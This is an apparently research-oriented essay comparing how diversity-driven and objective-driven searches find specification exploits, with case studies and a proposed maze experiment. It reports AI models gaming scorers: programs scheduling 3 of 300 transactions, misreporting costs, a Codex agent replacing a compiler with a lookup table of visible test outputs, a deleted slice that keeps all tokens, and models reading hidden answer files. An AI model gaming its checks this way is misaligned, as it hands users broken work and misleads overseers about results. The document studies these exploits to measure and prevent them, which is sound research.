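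Three of the tasks came from research on computer systems: scheduling requests to language models (PRISM), finding a cheap way to copy data between cloud regions (Cloudcast), and ordering 300 transactions for a database to process. The other two were geometry problems: packing circles into a square, and the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

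Oved and colleagues object to comparing methods by the number of programs they try. An evolutionary prompt includes the parent program and part of the archive, so one proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Sampling can therefore try about six programs for each one that evolution tries. With equal tokens, the best evolved program beat the best sampled one by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. Evolution had a large lead, 23% to 28%, only on the Heilbronn problem. The small margins depend on the model, though. These runs used GPT-5 mini, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average lead on the three systems tasks was 30%.

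Those figures exclude exploits. Before the audit, AdaEvolve's best score on transaction scheduling was 5.06 times that of independent sampling, by far the largest advantage in the study. The winning program had scheduled 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer had accepted it. Once the researchers required every program to schedule all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02.

To find such programs, they went through each run in order and reran a program only if it would have beaten the best valid program so far. This took about six reruns per run instead of 200. For PRISM, the logs already recorded how many requests each program had served. The table shows how many runs ended with an invalid program as their best.

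| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs that ended on it |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Serving 2% of the requests | 22 of 120 |
| Transaction scheduling | Scheduling 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Sending none of the data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Misreporting the price | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

(Seven of the winning Cloudcast programs would not run again, which leaves 113.)

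The two geometry problems served as controls because their evaluators check the output themselves. They had no exploits in 240 runs, while 18% of the PRISM runs ended on one. Scorer quality evidently has a very large effect on the exploit rate, and a researcher who compared search methods using a different scorer for each could easily mistake that effect for an effect of the search.

One of the Cloudcast faults shows how easily an audit can miss an exploit. Each program submitted a plan for moving the data and a description of the network the plan used. The simulator calculated the price from that description rather than from the real network, so a plan could deliver all the data and be priced at a fraction of its true cost. Rerunning the program gave the same false price. The researchers caught these plans only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

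In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of the run's candidates got that score. As with the falling creatures, counting candidates would mostly measure how often a run repeated its exploit. It would also make evolution look worse than independent sampling, which can't copy an earlier exploit because each sample starts from scratch.

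### What the audit can't compare

These counts don't support a ranking of the three methods. The three transaction scheduling exploits came from OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, and all 40 winning EvoX programs were valid. But if the method made no difference, there would still be about a 29% chance that none of the three exploits came from EvoX. On Cloudcast, EvoX was the method whose best program misreported its price, and on PRISM, each method had at least one run that ended on an exploit. The model may matter more than the method. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs that the researchers checked for transaction scheduling were valid, while three Cloudcast winners misreported their price.

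The more important comparison is with independent sampling, but Oved and colleagues don't report how many samples were exploits. On transaction scheduling, EvoX's best score was 1.04 times that of sampling both before and after the audit. If even one sample had received the inflated score for scheduling 3 transactions, sampling's best score would have been about five times higher before the audit, far above EvoX's. So either none of the 8,000 samples used this exploit or the comparison excluded invalid samples from the start. Even if no samples used it, that would be weak evidence, since only three evolutionary runs found the exploit in a total of 24,000 proposals.

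The study also doesn't report when the exploits appeared, except to remark that AdaEvolve's transaction-scheduling exploit came early, after few tokens. The ratios support this. AdaEvolve had already reached its inflated score within the equal-token comparison, which covers only about the first fifth of the tokens in the evolutionary runs because the pool of samples was too small to go further. More exact times should be recoverable from the logs, which record the score and time of every program and the tokens used by every model call. Someone could rerun each program that took the lead in a run and find how many tokens the run had used when the first invalid one appeared.

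This would show when an exploit appeared only if it became the best program so far. The counts in the table have a similar limitation, because they include only the best program from each run. That probably matters little for transaction scheduling, where the exploit scored about five times as much as any valid program, so a run that found it would almost certainly have finished with it as the best program. A weaker exploit, such as a program that dropped a few transactions to save a little time, could have scored below a valid program and been left out of the count.

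Even complete counts for both sides would not isolate the effect of diversity, because independent sampling lacks parents and selection as well as an archive. If evolution found more exploits than sampling, the reason could be that it edits high-scoring programs, not that its archive protects diversity. The missing comparison is between OpenEvolve and a search that selects on the score but keeps no archive, such as one that repeatedly edits its current best program. This would come closer to comparing quality-diversity search with objective-driven search, as long as both used the same model, prompts and number of tokens.

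Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a more promising set of methods for this purpose in *Let the Barbarians In*. They ran OpenEvolve and two other systems on ten tasks, including the three systems tasks from the audit. ShinkaEvolve, one of the other two, gives programs a bonus for novelty when it selects parents. They ran each system three times per task with each of two models, for 100 iterations per run. They found several exploits and describe examples, but don't say how many each system found. A difference in those counts would have been hard to interpret anyway, because ShinkaEvolve selects parents only from programs that pass a correctness check, and OpenEvolve has no such check.

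### A benchmark with hidden tests

Oved and colleagues had to build their checks after the runs had finished. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, prepared a hidden measure in advance. Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format, with about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The language model gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it can run as often as it likes. A second set of tests stays hidden until the end. For each finished program, the researchers calculate

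gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden ones combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test does both in one query. Zhao and colleagues say that the hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification. A reference program passes both sets, so the tests don't contradict each other.

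This fits the basic requirements for studying exploits, with the visible pass rate as the proxy score and the hidden pass rate as a measurement of the intended objective. The experiment also varied the search. Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode are agents, tools in which a language model writes, runs and edits code by itself. Zhao and colleagues placed each agent inside one of three outer loops:

- AIDE builds a tree of programs. It usually extends the one with the highest visible score, and it can also start a new draft.
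- Linear keeps editing the latest program and returns the last one.
- Autoresearch also follows a single line of edits but returns the program with the highest visible score.

None of these loops rewards a program for being different from earlier ones. AIDE's branches may produce some variety, but AIDE still chooses among them by score. The three searches SpecBench compares are therefore all score-driven or simple sequential searches, and none resembles novelty search or MAP-Elites.

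Nearly all the visible scores were close to the maximum, and the hidden scores were much lower. With Claude Code, the gap between them was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three loops. With Codex, AIDE produced the highest hidden score and Autoresearch produced the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE produced the largest gap, and the hidden scores were higher under Autoresearch and Linear.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that Autoresearch did badly with Codex because keeping the program with the best visible score amplifies any fault in the visible tests. That is plausible, but it ought to apply to OpenCode too. The results for Claude Code also suggest that the outer loop doesn't have a large effect. Linear returns its last program regardless of its score, so if choosing by visible score caused most of the gap, Linear's gap should be clearly smaller than the others, but it wasn't. Most of the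 pressure to pass the visible tests may come from inside the agent, which reads the test results and tries to fix whatever failed.

The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the runs, and in several settings the largest gaps grew. An earlier version of the study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, gives clearer figures for a tree search that speeds up small programs for graphics processors. The visible measure was how fast each program ran by itself, and the hidden measure was whether it sped up the training of a whole model. At step 10, the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that improved on the hidden one. By step 100, the difference was 57.8 points. This is some of the better evidence that objective-driven search accumulates misleading successes as it continues, though nobody ran a diversity-driven search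 for comparison. Some of those successes may be genuine but too small to affect the training of a whole model.

### Exploitation or poor generalisation?

A program may score higher on the visible tests than on the hidden ones because the search exploited the visible tests. It could also be a genuine but incomplete solution that handles each type of task separately but fails when a test combines them. The benchmark has clear examples of both.

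In one run, Codex was supposed to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. The agent compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and stored what they printed in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

The same run had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the lookup table because its visible score was higher. An archive that sorted programs by length could have kept both, leaving the researchers with a real compiler at the end. It would not have stopped the search from finding the exploit, and it might even have kept the exploit as a parent for longer. Still, users may care as much about which programs an archive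 keeps as about how soon the search finds an exploit.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. A typical failure was a database whose features worked individually but didn't share the information needed for queries that combined them. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, but Sims's creatures had no intentions either, and the database counts as a specification exploit if we judge only by the outcome.

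For comparing search algorithms, it matters more whether selection on the score caused the failure. If the language model can't write a database that passes the hidden tests, every search that uses it will end with a large gap, and the choice of algorithm will hardly matter. Three of the benchmark's results suggest that the model's limited ability accounts for a good part of the gap.

On SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were almost as high. But Ishibashi and colleagues found evaluation hacks more often with more capable models. The two results are compatible if SpecBench's gap mostly reflects limited skill and exploiting an evaluator takes some skill. This is only one possible explanation, because the tasks and methods also differ.

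Adding harder visible tests, which combined features, had mixed effects. The gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but hadn't been rewarded for it. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed for several other tasks. If exploiting weak tests were the main cause of the gap, better tests should have helped more consistently.

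The third result comes from a separate C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers never used SpecBench's tests, so neither they nor the model could have exploited them. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. It failed mostly by accepting invalid programs. About half of the hidden compiler tests came from a standard collection that this compiler was built to pass, so its gap might have been larger with unfamiliar tests. Because this compiler had a gap without exploiting the tests, not all of AIDE's median gap of 55 points on the same task should count as exploitation.

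A large gap also doesn't prove that a program is an exploit. A program that passes 60% of the visible tests and 20% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 points, but its visible score isn't high. An average gap of 45 points could come from a 45-point gap in every run, or from nearly half the runs ending on a lookup table while the others did well on both sets of tests. To count exploits, researchers would need to set a minimum visible score and a maximum hidden score, and report how many runs met both conditions. Comparing the selected program with others from the same run would also help, because it would show whether selection favored an exploit over a better program with a lower visible score.

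### Small edits and complete rewrites

Some search systems ask the model for a small edit, while others let it rewrite the whole file. Cheng and colleagues report that complete rewrites made exploits more frequent and harder to spot than small edits did. They give examples but no rates in that discussion.

In one PRISM run, the model rewrote the file without the variable that limited the memory of each graphics processor. This caused an error, but the program caught it and carried on without a memory limit. On Cloudcast, the model was only meant to improve the function that finds a path through the network, but it rewrote the whole program. The new version left out some of the data it was supposed to send and cut the cost by 90%.

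This could easily distort a comparison of search algorithms. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and changing to complete rewrites when the search needs more variety. A "diverse" search built on that advice will also have more chances to alter the rules of the task. If it then finds more exploits, the cause could be the variety of programs or the model's access to code that should have been off limits. Independent samples are also entirely new programs rather than edits of earlier ones, so their rate of exploits may differ from that of evolved programs for reasons unrelated to an archive.

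To separate these effects, researchers could hold the size of the edits constant while changing how the search chooses parents. They could also put the rules of the task in a file the model can't change and let it rewrite the rest. If complete rewrites still produced more exploits, being able to change the rules would not be the explanation.

### Exploits in high-diversity runs

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) seem to offer a more direct test in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, because they deliberately made some of their searches more diverse. When a language model reads a long text, it stores information about every token. The researchers used OpenEvolve to look for programs that decide which of this information to discard, and scored the programs by how well the model could still answer questions about the text.

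Two of four 500-iteration searches, all run with settings meant to increase diversity, ended on the same exploit. The programs were supposed to rank the tokens and keep only the best ones. The model had deleted five characters, `[-k:]`, from the line that selected the top of the ranking, so the program kept every token and scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 without compression. The evaluator hadn't checked how many tokens the program kept. With the missing characters restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

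There was one run with lower-diversity settings from the same kind of starting program, and Poudel and colleagues report no exploit in it.

| Islands | Population | Temperature | Ended on the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 0.7 | No |
| 9 | 400 | 0.7 | No |
| 9 | 400 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 9 | 400 | 1.2 | No |
| 12 | 600 | 0.9 | Yes |

(Temperature controls how much randomness there is in the text that the model writes.)

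Two of the four high-diversity runs found the exploit and the one lower-diversity run did not, which is hardly evidence of a difference. If the settings had no effect and two of the five runs found the exploit, the lower-diversity run would avoid it 60% of the time. The researchers also changed several settings at once. Both runs at a temperature of 0.7 avoided the exploit, so temperature would explain the results about as well as the number of islands. The high-diversity runs also exchanged programs between islands more often, which tends to make the islands more alike. Unlike novelty search and MAP-Elites, using more islands or a higher temperature does not reward a program for behaving differently. Poudel and colleagues ran five other searches with three islands and report no exploit in those either, but each lasted only 100 iterations and used a different mode of the language model.

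The exploit deleted only five characters, which is a problem for the idea that small edits are safe. Cheng and colleagues expected small edits to protect any code outside the section that the model may change. In a later, longer run, Poudel and colleagues found that OpenEvolve did not enforce that boundary. They had marked the line that selects the tokens as off limits, but the standard prompt never told the model about the markers, and the software accepted an edit to that line.

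That run also gives an approximate time to first exploit, which the other studies lack. It had 12 islands and a budget of 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073 its best program was valid and scored 90.7. By iteration 1,264 the exploit had replaced it as the best program, with a score of 95.6. If the search had stopped after 500 iterations, as the earlier ones did, it would have been a censored run and would have appeared to avoid this exploit. Two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds stalled before saving any results, so there is no way to tell whether 1,264 iterations is typical.

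## What the experiments share and what each leaves unmeasured

A fair test of which search finds more exploits needs both kinds of search, equal budgets and a known exploit. It also needs labels that separate exploits from other high scores, a record of when each run found an exploit, and enough runs. The table shows which of these items are present in ten of the closest experiments so far. It also includes a newer experiment from *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), because Metoyer planted an exploit in it.

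An empty cell means the experiment lacked the item or the researchers didn't describe it well enough to use. The last column gives the number of runs per algorithm, with 20 counted as enough. If one algorithm found the exploit in 4 of 20 runs and another in 12 of 20, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, but with 2 of 10 runs and 6 of 10, it could well be.

| Experiment | Diversity-driven arm | Objective-driven arm | Equal budget | Known exploit | Exploit labels | Discovery time | Enough runs |
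|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and Stanley, mazes | Novelty search | NEAT | Yes | | | | Yes (40) |
| Gravina and colleagues, mazes | Novelty search | NEAT | Yes | | | | Yes (100) |
| Lehman and Stanley, two-legged robot | Novelty search | NEAT | Yes | Doubtful (lunges) | Step counts | | Yes (50) |
| Nordmoen and colleagues, modular robots | MAP-Elites | Evolutionary algorithm | Yes | | | | Yes (30) |
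| Cully and colleagues, six-legged robot | MAP-Elites | | Yes | | | | No (8) |
| Nguyen and colleagues, pictures | MAP-Elites | Results not shown | | Yes | Informal | Digits only | No (5) |
| Mazouni and colleagues, trained policies | MAP-Elites, novelty search | | Yes | | | | No (10) |
| Fontaine and Nikolaidis, robot arm | MAP-Elites | CMA-ES | Yes | | | | No (5) |
| Oved and colleagues, program search | Three methods with archives | | Yes | Yes | Mainly winning programs | | Yes (40) |
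| Poudel and colleagues, program search | OpenEvolve with extra islands | | | Yes | By inspection | One run, roughly | No (1 per setting) |
| Metoyer, grid worlds | | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, planted | Use of the planted action | | Yes (20) |

Discovery time is the emptiest column, with no entry in nine of the eleven rows. The two entries are rough, and neither has an objective-driven result for comparison. The maze experiments recorded only the time taken to reach the goal.

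The five experiments that ran both kinds of search on equal budgets had no clear exploit, and the four that had a clear exploit lack a usable result for one kind of search. Combining the two groups can't supply the missing comparison, because the tasks, scores and algorithms all differ.

Some exploit labels are also too unreliable for comparing searches. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), a language model wrote programs for Cloudcast, the data-copying task from the program-search audit. Some programs looked for the scoring function in the running software and tried to use it to pick the best of several plans. Genuine programs reached about 0.01 and exploits typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This cutoff is sensible for cleaning up results, but it would miss any exploit with a lower score. It would also count more exploits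 for whichever search pushed scores higher, even if both searches had found the same loophole.

### A near miss

A second literature search also found no direct comparison, but it consisted of only two queries on a preprint server, so it is weak evidence that none exists. The closest result was Metoyer's experiment.

Metoyer trained agents by reinforcement learning in small grid worlds, including one where the agent has to get through a locked door. Agents earned rewards for solving the task and for relieving four artificial "needs" through events such as picking up an object or opening a door. CMA-ES had set the weight of each need. Metoyer then retrained agents on this reward, 20 times with an extra action that reset every need to zero and 20 times without it. Averaged over training, the success rate was 83% without the reset action and 14% with it. Before running the test, Metoyer had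 publicly registered the prediction that learning would collapse.

This is good evidence that researchers can plant an exploit and measure its effect over repeated runs. But the reset action did not exist while CMA-ES was searching for a reward, so that search could not exploit it. Other agents in the study earned a novelty bonus but never got the reset action. It would have made no difference to them anyway, because their reward did not depend on needs.

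An untrained agent tries actions more or less at random, so it probably used the reset very early. The harmful part was learning to prefer it. "Finding" an exploit can therefore mean either reaching it for the first time or learning to repeat it.

### Four stages of finding an exploit

A search can find an exploit in the sense that a candidate reaches it, which takes only one evaluation. That candidate may then score highly, the algorithm may keep it as a parent or in an archive, and it may appear in the final output that the researcher takes from the run.

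The comparison can come out differently at each stage. Suppose a search for walking robots has one toppling exploit. MAP-Elites has an archive of 10,000 cells, and objective-driven search has a population of 300. The numbers below are invented:

| Stage | MAP-Elites | Objective-driven search |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate reaches the exploit | After 4,000 evaluations | After 9,000 evaluations |
| The score rewards it | Best in its cell | Best in the population |
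| The algorithm keeps it | In 1 of 10,000 cells | In all 300 members, a few generations later |
| The final output contains it | As 1 entry in 10,000 | As the only kind of robot |

MAP-Elites found the exploit in less than half the time the other search took, but the exploit makes up 0.01% of its archive, compared with 100% of the other search's population. Someone who wants a varied collection of gaits would hardly notice the exploit in the archive, while someone who takes only the highest-scoring robot would get it from either search.

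An exploit can spread beyond one cell, though. Toppling needs a particular kind of body, so it can only fill the cells for such bodies. A flaw in the scorer may raise scores in any cell, as probably happened in Rainbow Teaming, the project from *AI Finds A Way* in which MAP-Elites exploited its scoring model.

A search can also reach a rewarded exploit without keeping it. *AI Finds A Way* describes agents that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft. By clicking on an item in the recipe book and quickly closing the inventory, an agent could get the reward for crafting the item without making it. This left the agent without a usable item, so agents that relied on the trick never got as far as a pickaxe. Agents that had first learned from recordings of the opening minutes of human games did not get stuck this way. The survey suggests that an agent will abandon the trick once it can reliably earn the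 larger rewards that come later, because the trick lowers its total reward. Even a purely reward-driven search may therefore drop an exploit if it has already found a behavior that earns more reward.

The published result can depend on the researchers as well as the algorithm. The long run by Poudel and colleagues ended with an exploit as its best program, but the researchers noticed this and reported an earlier, valid program instead.

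Safeguards also act at particular stages of a search. The exploit check by Ishibashi and colleagues inspects a program only after the evaluator has scored it, so it can prevent an exploit from spreading but can't delay the first one. The check would therefore look very effective in a study that measures exploits in the final population, but might show no effect in one that measures time to first exploit.

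### Three hypotheses

One hypothesis is that diversity pressure multiplies exploits. Designers usually close the easy exploits they notice, as Sims and Krcah did, so a search is more likely to have to pass through behaviours with low proxy scores to reach those that remain. MAP-Elites explores such behaviours, which objective-driven search rarely does, and improves what it finds. Mouret and Clune say that exploring more of the space helps MAP-Elites find different and often better peaks in the score, and an exploit is such a peak. Lehman and Stanley describe a suggestive case from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. When researchers set some of those pictures as explicit targets, the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again. Some exploits may likewise be easier to reach for a search that isn't aiming at them.

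The Motif researchers, who built a system for training agents to play the dungeon game NetHack, come closest to holding this view. *AI Finds A Way* reports that their agents, which had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down, recorded an unprecedented 40% success rate while staying on the first level. The agents ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made monsters change their appearance at random. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the game's reward function recorded a success. Previously tested algorithms hadn't found this exploit. The team speculated that their method explored more deeply and so exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. But Motif rewards progress as judged by a language model, not difference from earlier behaviour, so the result supports a link between exploits and stronger exploration more than a link between exploits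 and diversity.

The opposite hypothesis is that selecting for diversity reduces exploits by weakening the pressure to raise the score. Lehman and colleagues liken exploits to Goodhart's law, the observation that direct pressure to optimise a measure can corrupt it. If that pressure creates exploits, novelty search should produce few, because it doesn't select for the score. Lehman and Stanley supply part of the reasoning when they argue that following an ambitious objective tends to lead to dead ends, but they don't apply the argument to exploits in general.

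The hypothesis is more convincing for novelty search than for MAP-Elites, which still selects for the score within each cell. Mixed methods are harder to classify. *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (2020) describes one that gives more weight to novelty when the best score stops improving, and more to the score when new behaviours raise it. Such a search might perfect an exploit and then move away from it, so it would look more prone to exploits earlier in the run than later.

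A third possibility is that the kind of search makes no difference once coverage and budget are equal. On this view, a search finds an exploit by trying enough different candidates, for whatever reason, and its chances depend on how many of the possible candidates lead to the exploit. Lehman and colleagues give an example with a legitimate solution. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many reached it by spinning instead of steering as a well-known hand-made design does. A huge part of the search space produces spinning, and only a tiny part produces the well-known design. If exploits also take up large regions, almost any search will find them.

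No source states this hypothesis in full, but two are consistent with it. *AI Finds A Way* reports that different methods arrive at similar exploits, and Boldi and Spector suspect that the benefits of quality-diversity search come partly from the extra information it receives.

The three hypotheses predict different results depending on where the exploit is:

| Hypothesis | Exploit on the slope of the proxy score | Exploit off the slope |
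|---|---|---|
| Diversity multiplies exploits | Both kinds of search find it, but diversity-driven runs also find others | Most diversity-driven runs find it, and few objective-driven runs do |
| Diversity reduces exploits | Objective-driven search finds it sooner and in more runs | Few runs of either kind find it |
| No difference | Both find it equally soon and equally often, once coverage and budget are equal | The same |

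The maze results support the prediction that diversity increases exploits when following the objective does not lead toward them, though only by analogy. When following the objective does lead toward an exploit, objective-driven search probably finds it sooner, as the hypothesis that diversity reduces exploits predicts. Both hypotheses could also hold at different stages of the same run. MAP-Elites might reach more exploits than objective-driven search, while exploits make up a smaller share of the solutions it keeps.

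The strong form of the no-difference hypothesis already looks doubtful. On two tasks in the tests by Mazouni and colleagues, novelty search and random testing had equal budgets and similar coverage but found different numbers of faults. The tests counted faults rather than exploits, but if exploits followed the same pattern, equal coverage and budget would not be enough to make two searches find the same number of them.

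### Gaming the diversity measure

A search that rewards diversity gives its candidates another measure to exploit. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained language models to give answers that were both good and varied. For each prompt, the model wrote several responses, and training maximised

total reward + α · log det(L)

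Here α sets the weight of diversity, and L is a table of how similar the responses are to one another in meaning, as judged by another model. The determinant, det(L), is large when the responses differ. For two responses with similarity s, it is 1 − s², so identical responses (s = 1) get 0 and unrelated ones (s = 0) get 1. (The version they used in training adds a constant to keep the calculation stable.)

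On school maths problems, the reward depended only on the final answer, so the model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text to make its responses differ. If the added text lowered the similarity of two responses from 0.95 to 0.5, for example, their determinant would rise from about 0.10 to 0.75. In one case, the model correctly worked out how many coins a girl had, then added a multiple-choice question about powers of five.

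Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by reducing the diversity bonus for responses that had little to do with the prompt. The model then added text that was only superficially related. After a question about Bobby's lunch breaks, it made up a second question about walking Bobby's dog. The problem went away when a reward model judged the whole response instead of only the final answer. The paper gives examples but no rates. Its method is reinforcement learning with a diversity bonus, not novelty search or MAP-Elites.

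The results also depend on the formula used to measure diversity. In a simpler test, the model recommended a city to visit. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the average distance between responses, 85 of 100 answers named New Orleans or Asheville, because two groups far apart are enough to produce a high average. With the determinant, the model named 11 cities. Novelty search should be less prone to this problem because it measures distance only to the nearest neighbours, so a candidate in a crowded group scores low even if another group is far away.

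MAP-Elites has a similar weakness if candidates can influence their own descriptors. *AI Finds A Way* describes ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled each puzzle with the skills it required. Those labels determined the puzzle's cell in an archive based on MAP-Elites. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed skills the puzzles didn't need. The second model copied those skills into its labels, and mislabelled puzzles filled most of the archive. The researchers stopped this by showing the second model only the code, without the comments.

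These cases are specification exploits because they score well on a written measure but fail the designer's intention. A comparison should still count them separately from exploits of the proxy score. Objective-driven search has no diversity measure to game, so a combined count would give it fewer opportunities to find exploits. Faked diversity also inflates coverage. The ACES archive looked nearly full, so matching it with another search by the number of filled cells would have greatly overstated how much it had explored.

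## Designing the missing experiment: environments, algorithms and budgets

None of the existing experiments gave both kinds of search the same chance to find a known exploit. An experiment that did could start with a simulated maze, because there the experimenter can decide exactly where the exploit is. It could then move to walking robots in a simulator with real bugs, because planted exploits may not resemble accidental ones. A literature search found no experiment of this design, but most of its parts have a precedent.

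### A maze with two gaps

The robot and the proxy score would be the same as in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, where the score rises as the robot's final distance from the goal falls. The walls would have two narrow gaps, each a dead end 20 units deep on a map 200 units wide. A bug planted in the scoring program would record a distance of zero for any robot that ends its trial at the back of one particular gap, giving it the same score as a robot at the goal. A separate check, hidden from the search, would record where the robot actually stopped and whether it passed through a wall.

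Because the gaps are dead ends, the patched version only has to record the correct distance and can leave the walls unchanged. A gap that went right through a wall would be a more obvious loophole, but it would also let robots into new parts of the maze, so closing it would change what every algorithm could explore.

The first factor is whether the proxy score rises along the route to the exploit. The near gap is at the end of a blind alley beside the goal and runs towards the goal, so a robot's score keeps rising as it drives in. The far gap opens off a corridor that leads away from the goal, and the gap runs the same way, so the score keeps falling until the robot reaches the back. Both gaps should have the same width and the same driving distance from the start, or a difference in results could reflect a longer journey. Every version of the maze has both gaps, and the bug is in the near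 gap, the far gap or neither.

The second factor is whether the behaviour descriptor, which is the robot's final position, shows the exploit. In the visible condition, the program reports the true position, even inside a gap. In the hidden condition, it reports any robot inside a gap as being at the entrance. All other behaviour has the same descriptor in both conditions. If MAP-Elites uses cells 10 units square, a gap has two cells of its own in the visible condition and none in the hidden one.

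| Location of the bug | Descriptor shows the gap | Descriptor hides the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Near gap | Every search favours robots that drive in | Novelty search no longer favours them. MAP-Elites and objective-driven search do, because their scores rise on the way in |
| Far gap | Novelty search and MAP-Elites favour robots that drive in, and objective-driven search doesn't | No search favours them, because their scores fall on the way in |

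In the bottom right-hand case, MAP-Elites would still keep a robot at the entrance and breed from it, so one large mutation could carry a descendant to the back. Objective-driven search would rarely have a robot nearby. If MAP-Elites found this exploit more often, that would be because it keeps low-scoring robots in many places, not because it rewards the exploit for being different.

Six algorithms, three versions of the maze and two descriptors give 36 combinations, but these need only 18 separate sets of runs. Random sampling uses neither the score nor the descriptor, so one set covers all its combinations. Novelty search doesn't use the score, so it needs two sets, one for each descriptor. With 40 runs per set and 250,000 evaluations per run, as in the original maze experiment, the total is 180 million evaluations. The analysis would have to account for the combinations that share runs.

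### Choosing the difficulty

If every run finds the exploit, or none does, the experiment can't show which algorithm finds it more often. The maze runs by Herel and colleagues had this problem with the ordinary goal, which objective-driven search always reached on the medium map and never on the hard one.

Metoyer dealt with it by testing seven grid worlds in advance and rejecting two as too easy and two as too hard. For the held-out task, the better of two baseline agents had to have an average success rate between 0.05 and 0.85. The training tasks had no lower limit, and on one of them the better baseline averaged only 0.006. A maze experiment should set both limits. It could adjust the gap widths in pilot runs until at least one search finds the exploit in some runs but not all. The pilots should include both an objective-driven search and a diversity-driven one, so that the difficulty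 doesn't suit only one of them.

The difficulty of the real goal may also affect how often exploits are found. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues planted exploits in text games and had language models play them. In three puzzle games, most models used the exploits more often as the game itself got harder. The study didn't test evolutionary search, but a search that can't reach the goal also has more time to find something else. The route to the goal should therefore be the same in every version, and a second set of mazes could make it longer.

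Ranking requires more than one type of planted exploit. In the same study, Grok 4.1 Fast read a hidden file containing the answer in 56% of its trials, and GPT-5.4 mini never did. But GPT-5.4 mini used planted bugs in the games' code slightly more often, in 40% of trials compared with 32% for Grok. The difference in bug use is small, with about 25 trials per model, but testing only hidden files could easily have given a misleading ranking.

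The layout of a single maze could mislead in the same way. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018), which compared nine algorithms in at least 3,000 runs each, notes that most earlier maze studies used no more than four mazes, all designed by hand. After the first maze, the experiment should use generated mazes, with gaps placed by the same rules.

### Checking the exploit and the patch

Planting an exploit makes it easy to detect. Roth and colleagues give each exploit a function that returns 1 when an action triggers the exploit and 0 otherwise. In their Tower of Hanoi game, the bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which the rules forbid, and the function flags every such move. In the maze, the program would add a line to the log whenever it recorded a false distance of zero.

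Such a detector detects only exploits that the experimenter planted. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which applies the idea to command-line tasks, counts an agent as not hacking if it exploits some other weakness. An evolutionary search could easily find a second bug the experimenter didn't know about, such as a way to squeeze through a corner. The experiment should therefore count every candidate that has a high recorded score but fails the hidden check, and report the planted exploit separately.

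Looking for other bugs first also helps. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes how the developers of the language model MiMo-V2.6 had a dedicated agent attack their training environments, trying known exploits and looking for new ones. For the maze, a preliminary search could reward robots that score high but fail the hidden check.

The patch also needs a test. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) accepts a repair only if a correct solution still passes and the exploit now fails. In one training dataset, repairs for 290 of 324 exploits met both conditions. The equivalent test in the maze replays one robot that uses the gap and one that reaches the goal. The patch should lower the first robot's score and leave the second's unchanged.

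A simpler design would wall off the goal completely, so that any robot with a top score must have used an exploit. ImpossibleBench does the equivalent with programming tasks, by making the tests contradict the instructions. This design makes labelling easy, but it removes the legitimate solution. The main experiment needs both an exploit and a legitimate solution, because it should also test whether a search finds the exploit first or settles on the solution instead.

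### Six algorithms

The experiment would compare random sampling, one long objective-driven search, many short objective-driven searches, novelty search, MAP-Elites, and MAP-Elites with an irrelevant descriptor. Mouret and Clune used a similar set of controls in their retina experiment. They logged every candidate and sorted it the same way for every algorithm, which should work here too.

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
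|---|---|
| One long objective-driven run against random sampling | Building on high-scoring candidates matters |
| Many short objective-driven runs against one long one | Starting again helps or hurts |
| Novelty search against random sampling | Building on unusual behaviour matters, even without the score |
| MAP-Elites against novelty search | Competition on the score within each cell matters |
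| MAP-Elites against MAP-Elites with an irrelevant descriptor | The descriptor's information about behaviour matters |
| MAP-Elites with an irrelevant descriptor against one long objective-driven run | A large archive with weaker selection matters |

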